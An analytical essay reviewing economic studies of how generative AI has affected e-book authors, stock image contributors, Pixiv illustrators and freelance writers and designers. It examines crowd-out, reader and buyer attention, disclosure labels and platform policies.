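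More choice helps only if readers can find the books they want. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) calls the wider choice of middling books a modest gain if people can easily ignore the weak ones. Star ratings make that easier, since AI books tend to score lower. But readers have little information about a new book with no ratings, and the nested logit model does not subtract the time they spend searching from the benefit to readers.

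Concealed AI use also makes the benefit to readers harder to measure. The model estimates what books are worth to readers from their choices, which most of them made without knowing about the AI. This overstates the benefit to anyone who would have refused an AI-written novel. If the stigma disappeared, this objection would too, and readers' choices would be a better guide to what they get from the books.

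### Which authors use AI

AI books might attract fewer readers because AI makes books worse, or because the authors who use it are less popular. To separate these explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 e-books released between 2008 and 2025 in eight small subcategories, including fantasy, women sleuths and US travel. They ran AI detection on 9,120 of the books released from 2023 onwards. They chose authors at random and checked every recent book by each author that had a preview.

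More than 40% of the books by authors who first published in 2023 or later contained AI text, compared with about 10% of the books by established authors. Among established authors, those whose earlier books had attracted more readers were less likely to use AI.

In these subcategories, AI books released in 2025 got 78% fewer ratings than human-written ones. The difference shrank to 29% when the economists compared AI and non-AI books by the same author, so differences in who used AI explain a little over 60% of the gap.

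The data are consistent with a same-author figure anywhere from about 7% to 45%. The figure may also overstate AI's effect on a book, because authors may use AI mainly for projects they care less about. In 2023 the figure was 35%, and the economists attribute the improvement since then to better AI models. That is plausible, but the change is small compared with the uncertainty, and it almost disappears when they account for how many AI books each author had already published.

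A novelist who used AI and lost 29% of readers per book would need to publish about 1.4 times as many books to reach the same total readership. Doubling output would more than make up for the drop, unless the extra books took readers from the novelist's other titles. The comparison provides little evidence about the most prolific novelists because the economists left out authors with more than ten books.

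### If stigma is keeping better authors away

Today's AI books are a poor guide to the competition that would follow the end of the stigma if successful authors now avoid AI for fear of being found out. Judging by the same-author comparison, if authors using AI in 2025 had been a cross-section of all authors, a typical AI book would have attracted about 71% as many readers as a human-written one, rather than 22%.

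In that case, readers would gain more from AI books, while other authors, including the novelist who already uses AI in secret, would face stronger competition. AI books might start to reach the top 200 in each category.

But successful authors may have reasons other than fear of exposure to avoid AI. Many object to it on principle, according to the BookBub survey. Some may also have little to gain, since in an experiment by the economists Noy and Zhang, cited by Reimers and Waldfogel, a chatbot helped weaker writers most. And an author with a loyal readership may see more risk in releasing a weaker book than an unknown author does. If these reasons matter more than fear of exposure, the end of the stigma would bring fewer good authors into AI writing than the low adoption rate suggests.

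Stigma may also distort the measured adoption rate. An established author who fears exposure can publish AI books under a new pen name, which the study would count as a newcomer. Established authors may therefore use AI more than the 10% figure indicates, and some apparent newcomers may be experienced writers.

### Established authors' output

Reimers and Waldfogel also used the full count of the eight subcategories to look for crowd-out. They grouped authors who first published between 2010 and 2022 by the month of their debut, then tracked how many books each group released. Because authors' output changes over their careers, the economists compared groups at the same length of time after their debut. For instance, they compared the 2025 output of a group that debuted in 2020 with the 2021 output of one that debuted in 2016.

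Allowing for this, established authors' output was stable from 2020 to mid-2023 and rose from 2024 onwards. A larger group of debut authors would also release more books even if no one wrote faster, but this is unlikely to explain the whole rise because output was flat before mid-2023. In the latest version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel add that established authors' output of books without AI text remained stable, so the additional books seem to be mostly ones that contain AI text.

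This is good evidence against large-scale crowd-out among established authors up to the end of 2025, but the totals would look the same if some of them stopped publishing and others published enough to replace their books. Authors can also take a long time to react to lower earnings, especially if they write part-time or have a series to finish.

### More books and less money per book

These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Chakrabarty and colleagues, who found that new genre novels earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in most genres, even if they contained no AI text. The number of books authors release, the number of people who read them and the money they bring in are separate measures, and one can rise while another falls.

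An author who releases two books a year and earns $5,000 from each makes $10,000. If the author starts releasing three a year and each earns $3,000, income falls to $9,000 even though output has risen by half. At $4,000 per book, income would instead rise to $12,000, despite the lower revenue per book. Authors may also release more books because each one earns less, in which case rising output would be a sign of pressure on their incomes.

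A book can earn less without losing readers. If an author cuts the price of a novel from $4.99 to $2.99 to compete with cheaper books, the number of ratings may not change, but at the 70% royalty the author earns $1.40 less per copy. Income can similarly fall when readers switch from buying books to borrowing them through a subscription.

The two studies also cover different books. Reimers and Waldfogel found that usage of human-written books stayed roughly constant across all of Amazon's categories, but it could still have fallen in self-published romance or crime. They also measure usage on a logarithmic scale, where a decline confined to the few hits that dominate average revenue would barely show.

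Stable usage is evidence against a large loss of readers for human-written books across the store. But a loss of around 5%, which the nested logit model implies for 2025, would be much harder to detect in ratings that vary from month to month.

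## A stock image marketplace that labels AI images

Amazon's shoppers rarely learn which books contain AI text, so their purchases can't show how people behave once they know. The closest large market that permits and labels AI work is stock images, the ready-made photographs and illustrations that businesses, bloggers and journalists license. In December 2022, one of the largest stock platforms announced that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them. Goldberg and Lam (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, estimate that total sales rose by 82% as a result, while sales of images made without AI fell by 28%.

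The two economists don't name the platform, but they describe its rules and their method at length in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025).

### The platform's rules

Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and every image costs the same. The artist receives 33% of the price, or about $1 per image on a $30 plan for ten images. This differs from Kindle Unlimited, where authors share a pool, but artists can still lose sales because a buyer who uses one of ten downloads on an AI image has only nine left.

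Artists must label any image they made even partly with AI. Buyers can see the labels and filter their searches by them. Staff and software check uploads for undeclared AI, and the platform bans artists it catches lying and removes all their images. Artists also gain little by lying, because AI images sell at the same price as any others. Some artists probably still conceal their use of AI. Goldberg and Lam count undetected AI images as non-AI, so human-made work may have declined more than they estimate.

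### Branded and unbranded subjects

The platform banned AI images from its editorial content, which includes pictures that show real brands or illustrate the news. This gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group for a difference-in-differences estimate. They treated each of 1,841 search keywords, which together cover 3.3 million images, as a small market. In 395 of these markets, the keyword is a brand, such as Starbucks or Tesla, and artists could not sell AI images. The other markets, such as "tennis ball", consist mostly of pictures that the ban did not cover.

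The comparison assumes that both kinds of market would have changed by the same proportion without the new policy. They had moved together in the year before it, but in the branded markets 82% of new images sold, compared with 24% in the others. A change in buyers' budgets, for example, might therefore not have affected them equally.

A bigger worry is that image generators such as Midjourney were spreading outside the platform at the same time. A business could now generate a picture of a tennis ball instead of buying one, but a journalist couldn't generate a photo of a real Starbucks café. The method would wrongly attribute the lost tennis ball sale to the platform's new policy. Goldberg and Lam think few buyers switched to generators, because buyers come to the platform largely for reliable sourcing and clear rights.

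The platform announced the policy in December 2022 but put it into effect six months later. In the 2025 version, sales of non-AI images had already fallen by about 13% during those six months, before AI images arrived in large numbers. Goldberg and Lam attribute this to some artists leaving after the announcement, which gave buyers less reason to visit. Buyers generating their own pictures could also explain the fall. Either way, competition from AI images on the platform probably doesn't account for all of the later loss.

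Artists may also have moved into branded pictures to escape the competition, which would raise output in the comparison group and exaggerate the decline in unbranded pictures. To check this, Goldberg and Lam compared the unbranded markets with branded ones whose pictures looked very different. They still found crowd-out, but its size depended quite a lot on the comparison. The estimated fall in non-AI uploads shrank from 20% to 13%, and the fall in the number of artists making them from 22% to 17%.

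### More images, sales and artists, but fewer without AI

Goldberg and Lam's latest estimates are:

| Measure | Change for all images | Change for non-AI images |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality | +10% | +2% |

The number of images grew faster than sales, so sales were diluted and the average new image sold less often. Dividing the change in sales by the change in images gives a fall of about 23% in sales per new image, and of about 15% for non-AI images. Goldberg and Lam put the decline in the non-AI sales rate at 5%. They probably mean percentage points, because in 2025 they estimated a drop of 5.6 points from a base of about 33%, which is a relative fall of roughly a sixth.

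In the 2025 version, Goldberg and Lam measured an image's quality by its predicted chance of selling. They trained a model on older images to predict from a picture's content and tags whether it would sell, then used it to score new ones. Given one image that had sold and one that hadn't, the model scored the sold one higher about 72% of the time. A high score therefore means that a picture resembles those that sold before AI arrived, but it is weak evidence of craft or originality.

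Goldberg and Lam have become less positive about the variety of AI images. In May 2025, Goldberg told Waikar (2025) in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* that the AI images were not just copies of one another or of existing pictures. A year later, he and Lam reported that AI images cluster heavily around similar content, which may limit their value to buyers. They also reported that artists working without AI have moved into niches.

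### How many of the sales were new

Suppose the platform sold 100 images before the change. By the 2026 estimates it then sold 182, of which 72 were non-AI and 110 were AI. Non-AI artists lost 28 sales, so about a quarter of the AI sales replaced theirs and the other three quarters were additional. The same calculation on two of the older estimates gives a much less cheerful answer:

| Estimate | Total sales | Non-AI sales | AI sales | Share of AI sales that replaced non-AI sales |
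|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 version | 182 | 72 | 110 | 25% |
| 2025 version, main estimate | 148 | 68 | 80 | 40% |
| 2025 version, sales spread over later months | 113 | 66 | 47 | 72% |

The last two rows differ because Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when. Their main estimate assumes that every sale happened in the month of upload. As a check, they spread sales over later months to match the delays observed in a smaller sample. Most of the market's growth then disappeared, but the loss of non-AI sales hardly changed. The shares in all three rows are rough because they combine average percentage changes from many small markets. Even so, the loss to human artists is better established than the growth of the market.

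Even some of the additional sales may have replaced sales of older images. Goldberg and Lam count only sales of newly uploaded images, and they count each image once however often it sells. If a buyer picks a new AI image instead of a photograph from 2018, the sale counts as growth even though the photographer has lost a fee. They argue that most images sell only once because buyers want pictures that nobody else has used, which would keep this problem small. But contributors with large, old portfolios could be losing income in ways the estimates don't measure.

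More downloads don't necessarily mean that buyers pay more, either. Subscribers who used to leave part of their monthly download allowance unused might now use it for AI images at no extra cost.

### Artists who work without AI

The 29% fall in non-AI artists is a fall in the number of people who uploaded non-AI images in a given month. Some of those missing had left the platform, but others may have uploaded less often or switched to AI. Data from another marketplace, Adobe Stock, suggest that switching was plausible. In mid-2023, about 13% of the Adobe Stock contributors who used the sales-tracking service Stock Performer were uploading AI images. Most of them either still made about 90% of their uploads without AI or had switched to AI almost completely, according to Notebookcheck's *AI-generated images found to make more money on Adobe Stock*.

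Sales of non-AI images and the number of artists making them fell by almost the same percentage, so the average artist still making them sold about as many as before but uploaded about 20% more. The rise in the quality of non-AI images suggests that the weaker sellers were the ones who left. If so, the artists who stayed had already been selling more than average, and a typical one was probably earning less than before while working harder.

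In the 2025 version, non-AI sales became more concentrated among a few artists, which Goldberg and Lam took as a sign that some of those who left had held a meaningful share of their markets. Goldberg's remark to Waikar that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave" therefore seems too simple.

It is unclear whether sellers as a whole, including those who use AI, gained. The 2026 estimates imply that sales per active artist rose by about a quarter, while the 2025 estimates imply that they fell by about a fifth. Either way, an artist who makes images very cheaply could profit at a sales rate too low to support a photographer who pays for models and travel.

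Sales of non-AI images fell by 23% in subjects with fewer images than the median and by 38% in subjects with more, so moving into niches makes sense. Niches are still not safe, because the chance that a new non-AI image would sell fell by about seven percentage points in the smaller subjects and by four in the larger ones.

The platform requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, and a generated face may resemble a real person. Non-AI uploads fell by 17% in markets dominated by pictures of people and by 23% elsewhere. Goldberg and Lam suggest that the release rule helps artists set their work apart, but these artists' sales still fell by almost a third in both kinds of market.

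### Buyers who saw the label

Buyers on this platform bought AI images in large numbers, even though they could see which images were made with AI, filter them out, and buy human-made ones for the same price. In the 2025 version, the sales rate fell by 4.8 percentage points for all new images and by 5.6 points for non-AI ones, which suggests that labelled AI images sold about as often as the rest. AI images can therefore sell well even with a public label, at least for this kind of work.

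The label may still have cost AI artists sales. Suppose 100 buyers would choose an AI picture if it had no label, but 30 of them refuse it once they see one. The artist makes 70 sales, which looks like success, but the disclosure penalty is 30%. Measuring that penalty would require similar AI images without labels, which the platform doesn't allow. Because the platform charges a single price for everything, the penalty also can't appear as a discount on AI images or a premium on human ones.

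The policy lifted a ban rather than only removing a stigma, so the estimates combine the effect of AI images arriving with the effect of the platform accepting them. Goldberg and Lam found no sign that artists had come to approve of AI. On the contributors' forum, people working without AI asked how they could compete with someone who easily generates hundreds of images, and uploads of non-AI images fell by about 14% in the six months before the policy took effect.

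The market is still a discouraging example for a creator who uses AI in secret. After the platform let artists use AI openly, the number of active artists rose by about half, and each new image became less likely to sell.

### Whether this carries over to novels and signed art

Waikar presents the findings as a glimpse of the future for music, novels and films. One objection is that stock buyers need a usable picture and care little who made it. Also, when a company buys a picture for a leaflet, the company sees the label but the leaflet's readers don't. Someone about to spend ten hours reading a novel would see its label, and experiments in which readers rate labelled writing are better evidence of how that person would react.

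The reply is mostly right, though it overstates how indifferent commercial buyers are. *Always AI-free” says iStock* (Juniper, 2026) reports that the stock library iStock advertises its images as "always AI-free" while encouraging customers to edit them with AI. iStock presumably expects some buyers to care, out of principle or because they worry about copyright. AI work doesn't always sell to professionals either. CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, has received a great many AI-generated models but sold hardly any, according to *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026). Poor quality could explain that as easily as disapproval of AI.

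Human artists can also lose out where audiences follow individual artists. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that illustrators on Pixiv, a site for anime-style art, posted less after an image generator launched.

The stock image market is probably a good guide to work that buyers choose for its subject and rarely for its maker, such as blog illustrations and generic cover art. It is a poor guide to the work of a novelist or painter with a following. Lesser-known authors of genre fiction fall in between, because readers may be happy with any decent small-town romance but still prefer to think a person wrote it.

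### Copyright payments as a brake

Goldberg and Lam argue in the 2025 version that stronger copyright protection could help artists. Payments from AI companies for training on their pictures would compensate them for lost sales. If those payments also made image generators more expensive to use, fewer people would upload AI images, and crowd-out would slow. Goldberg and Lam do not say how large the payments should be, or whether buyers' gains outweigh artists' losses.

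Payments for training data would more plausibly compensate creators than limit the number of AI images. A developer that pays a lump sum has no extra cost each time someone generates an image, so unless it raises its prices substantially, an artist who can produce hundreds of images in an afternoon will hardly notice. A fee on every generated image would discourage mass uploads more directly. Goldberg and Lam did not measure how strongly output responds to cost, so their data can't show how high such a fee would have to be.

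Contributors already receive some money this way. Adobe (2024) announced a second bonus for eligible Adobe Stock contributors, linked to its image generator, Firefly. A bonus for past work adds to artists' incomes but gives them little reason to keep making pictures unless new uploads also qualify.

### Contributors' earnings in 2025 and 2026

Goldberg and Lam's 2025 version follows the platform for only about a year and a half after the announcement, and image generators have improved a great deal since. There seem to be no good figures on what stock contributors have earned more recently. In *The Silent Collapse*, CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, describes figures for photography as scarce and projects that the industry would lose $232 million to $698 million a year if AI displaced 5% to 15% of demand for stock images. Those percentages are assumptions, so the projection doesn't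 measure how much photographers have lost.

Contributors mostly report losses. Shotkit's *Is AI Replacing Stock Photos?* describes one who blames falling income on AI images uploaded by others. In a June 2026 discussion on an Adobe forum, titled *Sudden drop in Adobe Stock downloads*, one participant noted that mislabelled AI images were a frequent complaint on the forum. These accounts are weak evidence of a general decline because contributors whose sales are rising have less reason to post.

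The photographer Robert Kneschke counted 313 million AI images and 342 million others on Adobe Stock in April 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Two years earlier, there were 8.5 million AI images. Adobe disputes the AI share. Kneschke also reported that waiting times for new images had at one point exceeded two months, and that many photographers were facing mass rejections for the first time, usually because Adobe already had similar pictures. One contributor's acceptance rate fell from 95% to 20% or less.

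In May 2025 Adobe limited how many images each contributor could upload, based partly on past sales and acceptance rates. Such a limit slows dilution whether or not artists label their work honestly, but it favours people with a sales record over newcomers. It also leaves contributors less able to offset a falling sales rate by uploading more.

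## Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Companies that license stock images rarely care who made them, but fans of anime art often follow particular artists and pay them directly. Many of these artists post on Pixiv, a Japanese website for anime and manga-style pictures and comics that had more than 100 million registered users by 2024. Kim and colleagues analysed about 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023 to see how established artists responded once an AI tool could imitate this style well.

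Pictures on Pixiv are free to view, so artists have to make money in other ways. Some sell monthly subscriptions through Patreon or Pixiv's own service, Fanbox. Others draw paid requests or sell printed books. A free picture is partly an advertisement, because a viewer who likes it may bookmark it and later pay the artist. Most artists on Pixiv don't seem to be there for the money, though. Only 2.3% of illustrators and 9.4% of comic artists linked to a commercial site in most of their posts.

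Pixiv takes 10% of the payments it handles for subscriptions and requests, and it also sells advertising and premium memberships. It can profit from AI pictures that attract more visitors, even if human artists lose some of their viewers.

### The AI label

In October 2022, Pixiv (2022) announced that it had no plans to ban AI art completely. At the end of that month, it introduced a public label for work in which AI carries out "all or most of the production process" (Pixiv, *We have released new features addressing AI-generated work*, 2022). An illustrator who uses AI only for a first sketch doesn't have to disclose it. Uploaders set the label themselves, and viewers can choose to see fewer labelled works.

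Pixiv checks the labels with its own detection software, and users report pictures that look suspicious. When Kim and colleagues collected the labels again five months later, few had changed, so corrections are probably infrequent. Some AI pictures may still have gone undetected both times.

### Why comic artists serve as the comparison group

On October 3, 2022, the American company Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which produced anime-style pictures for as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22% of new illustration posts on Pixiv were AI-made, compared with 4% of comic posts. Kim and colleagues used this gap for a difference-in-differences estimate, comparing 674,668 incumbent illustrators, the more exposed group, with 59,887 incumbent comic artists. They also allowed for monthly changes in each subject's popularity, so that a new Pokémon game, for example, would not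 distort the result.

Comics were harder to make with AI than single illustrations because a character's hair and clothes have to stay the same from panel to panel. Kim and colleagues show two pictures of a character playing the guitar that NovelAI made from the same prompt. The guitar strap and shirt buttons differ between them.

This obstacle has since become much smaller. *MangaFlow* (2026) presents a system for turning a story into a sequence of manga pages, along with a test of how well such systems handle layout and consistency. In January 2026, the AI-generated manga *My Dear Wife, Will You Be My Lover?* was the best-selling young adult title at Comic C'moA, a large Japanese e-book shop, and ninth overall, according to Kotaku (2026). The Express Tribune reports that some reviewers complained about repetitive character designs and sparse backgrounds, but the manga still sold well. Researchers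 starting a study today could no longer assume that AI leaves comic artists mostly unaffected.

The groups overlapped even in 2022, when about a fifth of the comic artists made more than 40% of their posts in the illustration category. AI pictures therefore competed with some of their work too, which would make the estimated harm to illustrators too small. The estimate would be too large if viewers moved from illustrations to comics.

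### Illustrators posted less

Illustrators and comic artists had followed similar trends in uploads before NovelAI's launch. Over the next six months, illustrators' uploads fell relative to those of comic artists:

| Illustrators | Change in monthly uploads |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| With commercial links in most posts | −14.3% |
| Without them | −9.4% |
| Most productive 1% | about −15% |
| Rest of the more productive half | −7% to −10% |
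| Less productive half | about +7% |

The 14.3% figure for commercial illustrators may be too high. According to the study's coefficients, their uploads held up about 6% better than those of other illustrators after the launch. They appear harder hit only because commercial comic artists increased their uploads by about 12% relative to other comic artists. The 14.3% is right if commercial illustrators would have shared in that growth without AI, but too high if the growth came from something specific to comics, such as the return of large fairs after the pandemic. The overall result hardly depends on which explanation is correct, since other illustrators also posted less.

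The least productive illustrators averaged no more than one post a month, so their 7% increase amounts to less than one extra picture a year. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped these artists with sketches or details, which the label would not show.

A second study of Pixiv, *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei and Tyson, 2024), found that artists with old accounts stayed as active as before. But it looked at total uploads over time, without a comparison group, and did not separate illustrators from comic artists, so it could easily have missed a 10% shortfall among illustrators. It also found that about 4% fewer people started posting human-made work in early 2023 than in early 2022, which suggests that counting only established artists misses some of the crowd-out.

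### Viewers' attention

Attention fell more than uploads did. Kim and colleagues measured attention by bookmarks, which viewers use to save works to a personal collection. Because Pixiv records the date of each bookmark, they could count how many a post gained each month. After the launch, human-made illustrations gained 28.5% to 32.4% fewer bookmarks than if they had followed the trend for comics.

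This estimate is less reliable than the one for uploads, because illustrations and comics had already diverged in the two months before the launch. Kim and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large comics fair in August 2022, which may have led comic artists to advertise more.

Viewers' attention seems to have been limited. Wei and Tyson report that weekly uploads to Pixiv rose by more than 50% between October 2022 and May 2023, while the number of comments on new works stayed about the same.

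Neither study measured income, and a 30% loss of bookmarks does not mean an immediate 30% loss of earnings. Suppose an illustrator has 100 paying subscribers, and each month 5% of them cancel and five new people join. If the illustrator loses 30% of the attention that brings in new subscribers, only 3.5 join in an average month. After six months there are still about 92 subscribers, but the number eventually settles at 70. A study that ends after six months, as this one does, could therefore miss most of the loss even if it had income data. Income could also fall by less than bookmarks did if most of the lost viewers would never have paid.

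### Subjects with more AI pictures

If AI pictures caused these losses, artists whose subjects attracted more AI pictures should have had larger losses. Most posts on Pixiv are fan art of an existing series or game, so Kim and colleagues could test this across 57 subject categories. For each, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. The video game *Genshin Impact* had the highest ratio, while the manga *Jujutsu Kaisen* had almost no AI pictures.

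The estimates imply that if a subject gained 30 AI illustrations for every 100 illustrations posted before the launch, its human-made illustrations would lose about 30% more of their bookmarks than those of a subject with no AI illustrations. Illustrators' uploads would fall by only about 4% more. The link with bookmarks is strong, but the link with uploads could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

Competition from AI therefore explains the loss of attention better than it explains why illustrators posted less. Some may have stopped posting in protest, or to keep their work out of training data. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) found that digital artists on the website DeviantArt published 21% fewer works, relative to craft artists, after the site introduced an image generator and started including artworks in training data by default. Concern about training could account for much of that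 decline. Artists who withhold work for this reason may still be drawing as much as before and selling their work elsewhere.

### How exposed illustrators responded

Artists add tags such as "black hair" to their posts so that people can find them. Kim and colleagues identified the 10% of tags with the most AI posts relative to earlier posts. Before the launch, these tags made up about 20% of the tags used by the most exposed 15% of illustrators. After the launch, that share fell by about two percentage points, while other illustrators used these tags slightly more.

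Kim and colleagues see artists' reduced use of certain tags as an attempt to avoid the competition. Some of the decline would probably have happened anyway, because artists selected for using those tags unusually often tend to drift back towards the average. Artists can also drop a tag without changing what they draw, and doing so can make a picture harder to find.

Illustrators whose subjects attracted the most AI pictures also drew a slightly wider range of subjects, adding 0.06 a month compared with other illustrators, or roughly one extra subject every 17 months. An artist who had drawn only Pokémon might occasionally draw Naruto as well. This spreads the risk, but it is a small change for someone losing a large share of their viewers.

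### The competition came from newcomers

Very few established artists switched to AI. After the launch, 0.49% of established illustrators, or about 3,300 people, and 0.27% of established comic artists posted mostly AI work. About 23,000 new illustrators also posted mostly AI work, and they averaged 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. Illustrators who joined after the launch made about 90% of all AI content.

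The true adoption rate among incumbents was probably higher, because the label leaves out partial use of AI and some apparent newcomers may be established illustrators with new accounts.

Disapproval among artists may be one reason for the low rate. Kim and colleagues mention that art communities tend to regard AI users as "producers" instead of artists, but did not test whether this deterred anyone. Incumbents who had joined Pixiv recently were more likely to switch, perhaps because they had less reputation to lose. They may also have spent less time learning to draw.

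Viewers seem to have minded AI less than artists did. Viewers could see which illustrations were labelled as AI, but in the first few months after upload these still gained about 63 bookmarks a month, compared with about 75 for human-made ones. Wei and Tyson found that AI works received about 20% of views in 2023 but only 12% of comments, and that artists who work without AI commented far more on human-made pictures. But AI users also wrote fewer captions, which gave people less to reply to.

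Later evidence from Japan supports this. After the AI-generated manga *My Dear Wife* topped a chart at Japan's biggest e-book store, the manga author and editor Kazuaki Ishibashi suggested that perhaps only creators care whether a manga is AI-made (Automaton, *AI-generated manga becomes top-ranked in Japan’s biggest e-book store*). Readers also voted an AI-generated entry into first place in a contest for new manga artists, but the publisher Shueisha disqualified it (Automaton, *Shonen Jump publisher disqualifies AI-generated manga after it ranked no. 1*).

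Disapproval of AI can be costly for artists who live on commissions. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 members of a Chinese community that buys and sells anime-style commissions. Members expected artists to oppose AI publicly, and they sometimes challenged an artist suspected of using it to draw a new picture on a livestream. Experienced artists and buyers then voted on whether the disputed picture was AI-made. Each side often staked two to three times the price of a commission, and some people took a refusal to draw as a sign of guilt. These buyers pay for an artist's effort as well as the picture, so they have more reason to object to AI than someone browsing Pixiv for free.

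Artists also have good reasons to avoid AI that are unrelated to stigma. Someone who draws for pleasure gains little from a machine that does the drawing, and most Pixiv artists apparently weren't trying to earn money there. The tools of 2022 also took practice to control. Disapproval probably held back some professionals, but it is unlikely to explain most of the low adoption in the first six months.

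### What wider adoption might change

The prominent manga artist Inio Asano said in July 2026 that AI greatly improves the quality of the work but that Japanese publishers still can't openly allow it. Asano's series *Mujina Into the Deep* is on hold until 2027, partly in the hope that this will change, according to 楊 (2026), in *日漫畫家停更原因「等AI限制解除再來畫」...品質會提升很多*.

Almost no established illustrators had taken up AI when Kim and colleagues collected their data, so the effect of many doing so can only be inferred. If one in ten posted as often as the AI newcomers, established illustrators' total uploads would rise by nearly 90%. If those artists only doubled their output, the total would rise by 10%. Doubling may be closer to what most would do, since the typical AI user in Wei and Tyson's data posted five works in total and the typical human artist four. A few very prolific accounts pulled up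 the newcomers' average.

Established artists might still be tougher competitors than the newcomers were, even if they posted far less, because they already have followers and can correct mistakes that a beginner would miss. The most popular human-made works on Pixiv had about three times as many views as the most popular AI works, but this lead might not last if the best illustrators used AI too. An illustrator who already uses AI in secret would lose much of their advantage if others became less reluctant to use it.

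Wider acceptance could also reopen ways of earning money that platforms have closed to AI users. Over two days in May 2023, Fanbox and three other Japanese sites that sell creators' work banned or restricted AI content (Pineda, 2023, *DLsite, Ci-en, pixiv FANBOX, Fantia Ban AI-Generated Content*). Until then, 16.4% of AI works on Pixiv had linked to Fanbox, compared with 5% of human-made works. Pixiv also stopped artists from accepting requests for AI work because, it said, some clients were sending the same request to several AI users and cancelling the rest as soon as one accepted (Pixiv, 2023).

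After these bans, AI pictures could still take viewers from human artists on Pixiv, but the people posting them could no longer sell subscriptions or requests through Pixiv itself. If the stigma faded and Pixiv lifted the bans, AI users would compete for subscribers and clients as well as viewers. Illustrators who depend on income from subscriptions and requests could then lose more than they did in 2022 and 2023.

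### Separate pages and upload limits

Kim and colleagues suggest that platforms give human-made art its own pages, so that people searching for it aren't diverted to AI pictures. Pixiv had a filter and separate rankings for AI work during most of the six months after NovelAI's launch, and illustrators still lost attention. But the filter was off by default, and many users didn't know it existed, according to Automaton's *pixiv to tackle the issue of AI art misuse, imitation, data collection* (2023). A separate page that everyone sees might work better.

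Wei and Tyson also suggest limiting mass uploads. At the end of May 2023, Pixiv (2023) banned users from posting so much that they monopolise space on the site. Weekly uploads fell by about 10% around that time, and the number of new artists joining began to rise again. Wei and Tyson credit the stricter rules, but the effect of the posting rule alone is unclear because the Fanbox ban came in the same month and some human artists had left in protest at the misuse of AI.

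A cap of 20 illustrations a month would restrict many of the heaviest AI users and very few human artists. AI newcomers posted more than 20 in about a fifth of their months on the site, while 99% of incumbent illustrators had averaged about 12 or fewer a month before the launch. The cap would not limit established illustrators who use AI to go from two pictures a month to six, and much of the new competition could come from them if the stigma fades.

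## Freelance writing and design, where clients use AI themselves

Freelance copywriters and designers can lose work when their clients use AI to do it themselves, whereas Pixiv's illustrators lost viewers to other people's AI pictures. Many freelancers also use AI on the jobs they still get, and whether the client knows this can affect how much the client pays.

### Contracts and earnings up to April 2023

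The earliest evidence comes from Upwork, an online marketplace where clients post jobs and freelancers apply. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 80,000 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. It compares people who sold writing, proofreading and copyediting with people in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to the other group.

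The economists repeated the comparison for designers, image editors and artists, starting from April 2022, when OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2. Jobs fell by 2.1% and earnings by 5.2%. Coincidence is unlikely to explain both results, because the tools came out at different times and affected different people. The losses were still growing when the data ended.

These percentages probably understate the losses. Most freelancers started no job in a typical month, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists used a substitute called the inverse hyperbolic sine. With so many zeros, a 0.02 drop on that scale doesn't mean 2% fewer jobs. In their more detailed estimates, a writer's chance of starting a job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth, and writers who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs.

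Suppose 120 of every 1,000 writers used to start a job in a given month and averaged two jobs each, for a total of 240. Afterwards, 108 writers find work and average about 1.9 jobs each, for a total of 206, a fall of about 14%. A similar calculation shows earnings falling by about 15%, though the estimate for writers who had work is imprecise.

Few of these freelancers were making a living on Upwork. They earned around $200 a month there on average, so a 15% loss came to about $30. Hui and colleagues could not see what they earned elsewhere, or tell whether writers got less work because clients wanted less or because the writers applied for fewer jobs.

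### Fewer job posts

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) counted job posts rather than following individual freelancers. They used about 1.2 million fixed-price posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large marketplace they don't name, and grouped them by the skills clients asked for. They then compared "automation-prone" jobs in writing, engineering and software development with jobs in data entry, video services and audio services.

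Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for automation-prone jobs had fallen by 21% relative to the comparison group. Posts for writing jobs fell the most, by 30%, with estimates from three other statistical methods ranging from 21% to 32%. Posts for graphic design fell by 18% in the year after the first image generators came out.

The economists also checked how often people searched Google for ChatGPT together with each kind of work, such as "ChatGPT writing". Posts fell further in the categories people searched for more, which supports the view that clients were turning to AI.

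The result for writing is more secure than the one for design. Writing fell from 10.0% of the marketplace's posts before ChatGPT to 7.9% afterwards, while the three comparison categories together grew from 12.4% to 13.6%. Relative to those categories, writing fell by about 29%, close to the main estimate. But graphic design rose from 22.2% to 24.3% of posts after image generators arrived, growing almost as fast as the comparison group.

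The two design figures probably differ because the main method gives every country equal weight, so a fall in many small markets can outweigh steady demand in a few large ones. Demirci and colleagues report that their results hold when they pool the countries, but judging by the shares, designers as a whole seem to have lost much less than 18% of their potential jobs.

### Why the two studies' figures differ

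Hui and colleagues measured how much work each freelancer got, while Demirci and colleagues measured how much work clients advertised. The amount of work advertised can fall much further than the amount each freelancer gets.

Many job posts never lead to a contract. In Demirci and colleagues' data, clients awarded as few as a quarter of them. Suppose clients post 100 jobs and award 25. If posts then fall by 20% to 80, but clients award 30% of them, freelancers still get 24 jobs, only 4% fewer than before. This could happen if the clients who switched to ChatGPT were mostly those who had been unsure about hiring anyone.

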